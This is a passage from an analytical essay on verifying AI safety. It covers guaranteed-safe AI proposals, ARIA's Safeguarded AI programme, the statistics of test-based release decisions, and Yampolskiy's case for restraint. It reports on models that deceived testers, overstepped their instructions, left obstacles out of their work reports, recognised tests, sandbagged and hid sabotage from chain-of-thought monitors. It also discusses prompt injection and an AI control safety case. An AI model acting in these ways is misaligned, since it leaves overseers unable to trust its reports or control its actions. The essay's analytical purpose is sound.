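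Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a system that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious bound. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about its starting point. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

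This is a convincing objection to a proof that covers every sequence, but Dalrymple and colleagues also make a much less demanding proposal, for synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of known pathogens without simulating the body. Proving that it always does so looks feasible, and the check would make those pathogens harder to obtain. However, it wouldn't stop a customer from ordering a new virus that isn't on the list, or from ordering harmless-looking fragments and joining them together.

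Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme based on these ideas, replies that Guaranteed Safe AI requires only a quantifiable bound on the risk. That is true of the 2024 paper, but Dickson's criticism does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro, who describe systems that provably cannot do harm. A bound has to be very low to be useful against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each order had an independent 1% chance of yielding a dangerous pathogen, the chance that at least one of 500 orders would yield one is more than 99%.

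Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. But a proof of safety has to cover every way that things could go wrong, which takes more knowledge than an attacker needs to understand one plan that works. For example, someone could know enough to make one dangerous virus without being able to say which of all possible genetic sequences are harmless.

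They also point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Making assumptions explicit has one practical advantage, because a machine can then monitor some of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup system if they appear. Our car could measure how well its tyres grip the road and slow down on ice. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes such monitoring but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The guarantee is conditional, though,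 and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds. Monitoring fails where no sensor can give a warning in time, as with the child behind the van.

It also helps little with conversation. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could describe human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI will not exploit it. We can put an upper bound on a pedestrian's speed, but we know of no similar bound on what a sentence might persuade somebody to do. If the world model allows listeners to do anything, no sentence is provably safe. A chatbot under this rule would have to stay silent or choose from answers that people had approved in advance.

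Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. This could help, but people would still have to trust the factory or inspect what it makes.

Dickson expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help as much with modelling the world. Results since then support that view, because the large successes have been proofs about software, where the rules of a processor can serve as the world model.

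### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a test of these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes the original plan, in which powerful AI would stay inside a secure facility and produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees for their intended uses. The programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through such a "gatekeeper". In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

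The plan then changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to open-source tools for modelling and verification.

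ARIA later dropped its planned second round of applications that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make risky dual-use AI openly available. ARIA (2026) announced in April that Nora Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

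These reasons do not include the physical world proving too hard to model, but the change does take the programme away from the problems Dickson described. ARIA defines the new scope as attacks made by sending bits through wires, and argues that these can reach a system only through a bounded set of routes. The new work is also useful without international agreement, because a verified firewall makes a power company better protected whatever AI its attackers use. A gatekeeper gives no protection against a developer who ignores it.

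The programme has yet to show that its original idea works. As of December 2026, ARIA's web page described no AI system in use that controls a physical process under a proof of safety. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with companies to test AI tools. The best precedent that Ammann cites is an older programme on ordinary software, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs helped keep intruders out of the software but did not establish that the helicopter would fly safely.

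Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The revised plan therefore funds tools that help people examine specifications, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also lists matching a proof to the right system as an unsolved problem.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, and the programme ends in late 2027. The projects range from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. The containment work is closest to the original aim, because it could put a proved barrier around a model even if nothing has been proved about the model itself.

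## Releasing AI models on test evidence, and the case for not building them

Developers release large language models without proving that they are safe. They run a model on test cases, look at what it does wrong and decide whether the results are good enough. This method isn't sound, because a model that passes may still be unsafe, but it can be used on any model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI used it on two successive models, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

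### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Both models followed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra better at staying within its authorised scope.

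OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

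GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's summary of the test results. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, an agent might find that a file it needed was missing and hand in the work without mentioning this.

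OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known weakness in honest reporting, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The company evidently judged this weakness tolerable. Tests can measure how often a model leaves something out of its reports, but people still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

Outside testers also examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological misuse. One of its benchmarks asks the model for help evading biological screening. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. With the full production safeguards, every variant refused every request.

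The test evidently worked, since it found a weakness in time to fix it. But the perfect score afterwards is weaker evidence than the same score on a first attempt, because a model changed in response to a benchmark may do better on the benchmark's requests than on similar ones outside it.

### What a clean test record establishes

A bad test result is easy to interpret, because a model that deceives its testers is capable of deception, but interpreting a good result requires statistics.

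Suppose a model fails with the same unknown probability p each time someone uses it. Suppose also that the n test runs are independent and come from the same mix of requests as real use. The probability that all n runs go well is

(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians say that 3,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. For other values of n, the bound is close to 3/n.

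| Test runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with 3,000 clean test runs may never fail, but the tests do not rule out 1,000 failures a day. That many failures may be acceptable if the model fails to mention a missing file each time, but it is unacceptable if the model deletes a customer database each time.

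The halving of flags in the Codex simulation is hard to interpret without the actual counts, because a fall from 2,000 to 1,000 and a fall from 20 to 10 are both halvings. Relative comparisons like this help a developer choose between two models, but they don't establish that either is safe enough.

Suppose a failure must never happen, and users will run the model N times in total. After n clean test runs, there could still be up to about 3N/n failures over the model's lifetime. Getting this figure below 0.01 takes more than 300 test runs for every use, which might be possible for a system that will be used once, but not for a chatbot.

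A small failure rate is more serious when attackers can keep trying. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. The model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 330 attempts. In another test, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, under which the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's attempts.

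Developers can also test more than one model. Suppose a company tests one candidate after another, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and releases the first to complete 3,000 runs without a failure. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after 14 candidates, one has probably passed. Anyone who sees only that model's results will think it safer than it is. There is no sign that OpenAI did this in autumn 2026, but shelving a model and testing the next one carries this risk unless the company corrects for the repeated testing.

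### When real use differs from the tests

The bound applies only to the mix of requests that the testers sampled. Suppose one real request in 500 is of a kind that nobody thought to test, and the model fails on all of them. The model can pass all 3,000 test runs and still, at a million uses a day, fail 2,000 times daily, twice the maximum that the bound seemed to imply. A larger test of the same design would be even more misleading, because its tighter bound would be further from the real failure rate.

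Test runs may also be less independent than they look. If testers write 30 scenarios and run 100 rewordings of each, they have 3,000 runs. But a model that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle most of the others, so the evidence may be closer to that from 30 independent runs than from 3,000.

Many safety tests are not designed to resemble real use. OpenAI built some of its conversation tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses and compare models, but it does not show how often users will see a failure.

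The Codex simulation is closer to real use, but it covers tasks from inside OpenAI, and a hospital or an airline will give an agent different work. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Monitoring after release avoids this problem because it observes the requests people actually make. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. But unless the monitor blocks an action in time, it detects a failure only after someone has been harmed.

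### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to run their full pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the cars would have passed each time.

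A language model can behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only about 30 of the 3,000 test runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. If all 3,000 go well, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is about 10%, so the tests no longer rule out 100,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no upper bound on that rate.

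Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises. OpenAI's measure counts cases where the model, in its chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer), reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. It misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing this down.

Reading the chain of thought is also one of the main ways to catch a model that misbehaves, and it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

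Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. He infers from GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, which goes a little too far. If the newer model recognises more of its tests, similar scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, where it could be better, worse or no different.

### Why solving the halting problem would not close these gaps

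These gaps come from sampling. The 3/n bound doesn't depend on any property of programs and applies equally to light bulbs. An exhaustive search could already determine everything a fixed language model will ever output, but it would take far too long, so developers sample instead. A solution to the halting problem might be just as slow, in which case it wouldn't change how they test models.

Suppose somebody invented a machine that instantly answered any precise question about what a program will do. The machine could establish whether any input would make a model output "delete all files", which black-box testing cannot do. It could also expose a model that behaves well only during testing, if somebody had defined the bad behaviour precisely.

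The machine would be much less useful for a decision like the one about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI would first need to define formally what counts as leaving out an obstacle. The machine would then answer that some inputs make the model do this, which OpenAI already knew. OpenAI needs to know how often it will happen with the requests people send, which depends on the people as well as the program. It would have to estimate that from a sample of requests, and next month's requests may be different.

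### Safety cases

Test results alone don't determine whether to release a model, so someone has to argue from them to a decision. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways do this by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As well as listing test scores, the developer must state which use the claim covers, what risk would be acceptable, and why the evidence supports the claim.

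*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which Korbak, Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, works through a hypothetical example in which an AI company wants to use a language-model agent internally and has to argue that the agent will not leak sensitive data. A red team (people who play the attacker) builds versions of the model that try to leak data in an imitation of the company's systems, while the company uses its monitoring to try to stop them. The argument relies on this test and doesn't assume that the agent is well behaved.

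If the red team rarely succeeds, the company still has to defend three claims before it can conclude that the real agent is safe enough:

- The red team got the model to use its full ability to leak data.
- The monitoring and other safeguards will work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The company's estimate of the risk in real use, which it extrapolates from the test results, errs on the side of caution.

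This design deals with much of the Volkswagen problem. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gains nothing here, because the red team has built it to attack. But a model might deliberately attack badly to make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The results for GPT-6 Astra make this a realistic concern, although they come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors.

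The claim about safeguards raises the earlier problem of tests that differ from real use. Writing the claim down doesn't solve that problem, but reviewers can then see what to challenge. They could find, for instance, that the company has given its agent access to a new database since the test.

A safety case can also include proofs. If somebody has proved that the agent's code can reach the network only through one gateway, the red team can concentrate on that gateway. The overall argument is still not a proof, because it also depends on estimates and on somebody's decision about how much risk to accept.

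### Yampolskiy's argument for restraint

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that no such argument could be good enough for the most advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control it. The best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers insufficient when human survival is at stake. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless somebody shows that people can control it, which nobody has done.

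This is stricter than the proposal to run only systems that carry a proof, because Yampolskiy doubts that an adequate proof is possible. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can verify an advanced AI system perfectly.
2. A failure of such a system could destroy humanity.
3. With so much at stake, no remaining risk is acceptable.

Computability theory supports, at most, the claim that perfect verification is impossible. It does not determine whether a failure could destroy humanity, which depends on what AI systems will be able to do and what people will connect them to. It also does not determine how much risk is acceptable, which is an ethical question.

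Even that support is partial. The theorems rule out a universal checker, but the 2021 critics said that extending this result to any particular AI system proves too much. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, which he calls "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He limits his argument to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. But no theorem shows that every such system is impossible to verify, and a gate that accepts only changes proved to meet a precise specification would keep even a self-improving system within it.

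He gave another reason for doubting verification in a 2017 paper on verifiers. Whoever or whatever checks a proof may make a mistake, and so may anyone who checks the checker, so people can never be completely certain. This is true, but it applies to every proof in mathematics. A 300-line proof checker that many people have examined leaves much less room for doubt than a specification of "do not harm people".

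Computer scientists often build useful tools, such as Rust's borrow checker, for problems they know to be unsolvable in general. Claude's proofs that 239 programs halt are another example of success on particular cases. These examples also call into question the demand that somebody first show the control problem to be solvable, and Yampolskiy's claim that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it. He argues, reasonably, that a solution to the hardest case would also handle the easier ones. But the easier cases could be solvable even if the hardest is not, and he leaves them for future work.

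The premise about verification doesn't need a theorem, however. Nobody can currently verify a frontier model against a serious safety specification, because the networks are too large and nobody has written the specification. This is a better reason than Rice's theorem for deciding whether to build something in the next few years. It could also disappear as methods improve, so it fits the 2024 book's conditional advice better than a claim of permanent impossibility would.

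### How much risk is acceptable

The weakest premise is that no risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". That fairly describes the outcomes, since humanity either survives or does not, but a 1% chance of extinction is still much better than a 50% chance. His phrase "Safer AI" also assumes that safety comes in degrees.

Taken strictly, the premise that no risk of extinction is acceptable also rules out not building advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction this century without advanced AI, for example from engineered pandemics, and that AI would halve this risk but add a 5% risk of its own. Most people would then choose not to build it, because building it would raise the total risk from 2% to about 6%. But neither option is acceptable under the premise, because both carry some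 risk of extinction.

A threshold is easier to defend, such as a rule that nobody should build a system unless its risk of causing extinction is below one in a million. The case for restraint is then that developers cannot show that the risk is so low. Statistics supports this much more directly than the halting problem does, because establishing the figure from experience alone would require about 3 million comparable systems that had all run without a catastrophe.

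The obvious reply is that people use aircraft, medicines and bridges even though no technology is perfectly verified. Society would have very little technology if it insisted on certainty. Yampolskiy expected people to reject mistakes by machines even when machines make them less often than humans do. That prediction has not held up well for everyday errors, since huge numbers of people use chatbots that make mistakes.

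But aircraft engineers can also rely on knowledge of a system's parts, which is missing for AI. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from what they know about the parts. If two systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, and either one can land the aircraft, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

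This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. An AI developer can't assume that for a model that rarely misbehaves and a monitor that rarely misses misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves deliberately may choose occasions when the monitor is likely to miss it. The two failures then tend to occur together, and the combined risk can be almost as high as the risk from the model alone.

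### Failures that nobody can learn from

Aviation also became safe by learning from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently. Yampolskiy replies that people will have several attempts at controlling weaker AI systems but only one at the hardest case. If a failure kills everyone or permanently removes people's control, nobody can correct the design afterwards.

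Accepting a 0.1% failure rate and fixing problems as they arise is reasonable if each failure means an afternoon of extra work, but not if the first failure would be impossible to recover from. The same model may be capable of both kinds of failure, so a developer needs a separate argument for each.

People can still learn something before an irreversible failure. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was more deceptive than the company would accept. Results like this show which training methods produce deceptive models and which tests detect them. But developers then have to apply these lessons to a more capable model, which may recognise more tests and have more opportunities to do harm. The tests again differ from real use, this time because they were run on a different model.

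People have also risked an irreversible failure without practice runs or certainty. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, by a wide margin, and went ahead. They could use well-tested physics to predict how a fireball would behave at temperatures nobody had yet produced. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained model will behave as it becomes more capable. Developing one would answer the case for restraint better than any number of test runs without failures.
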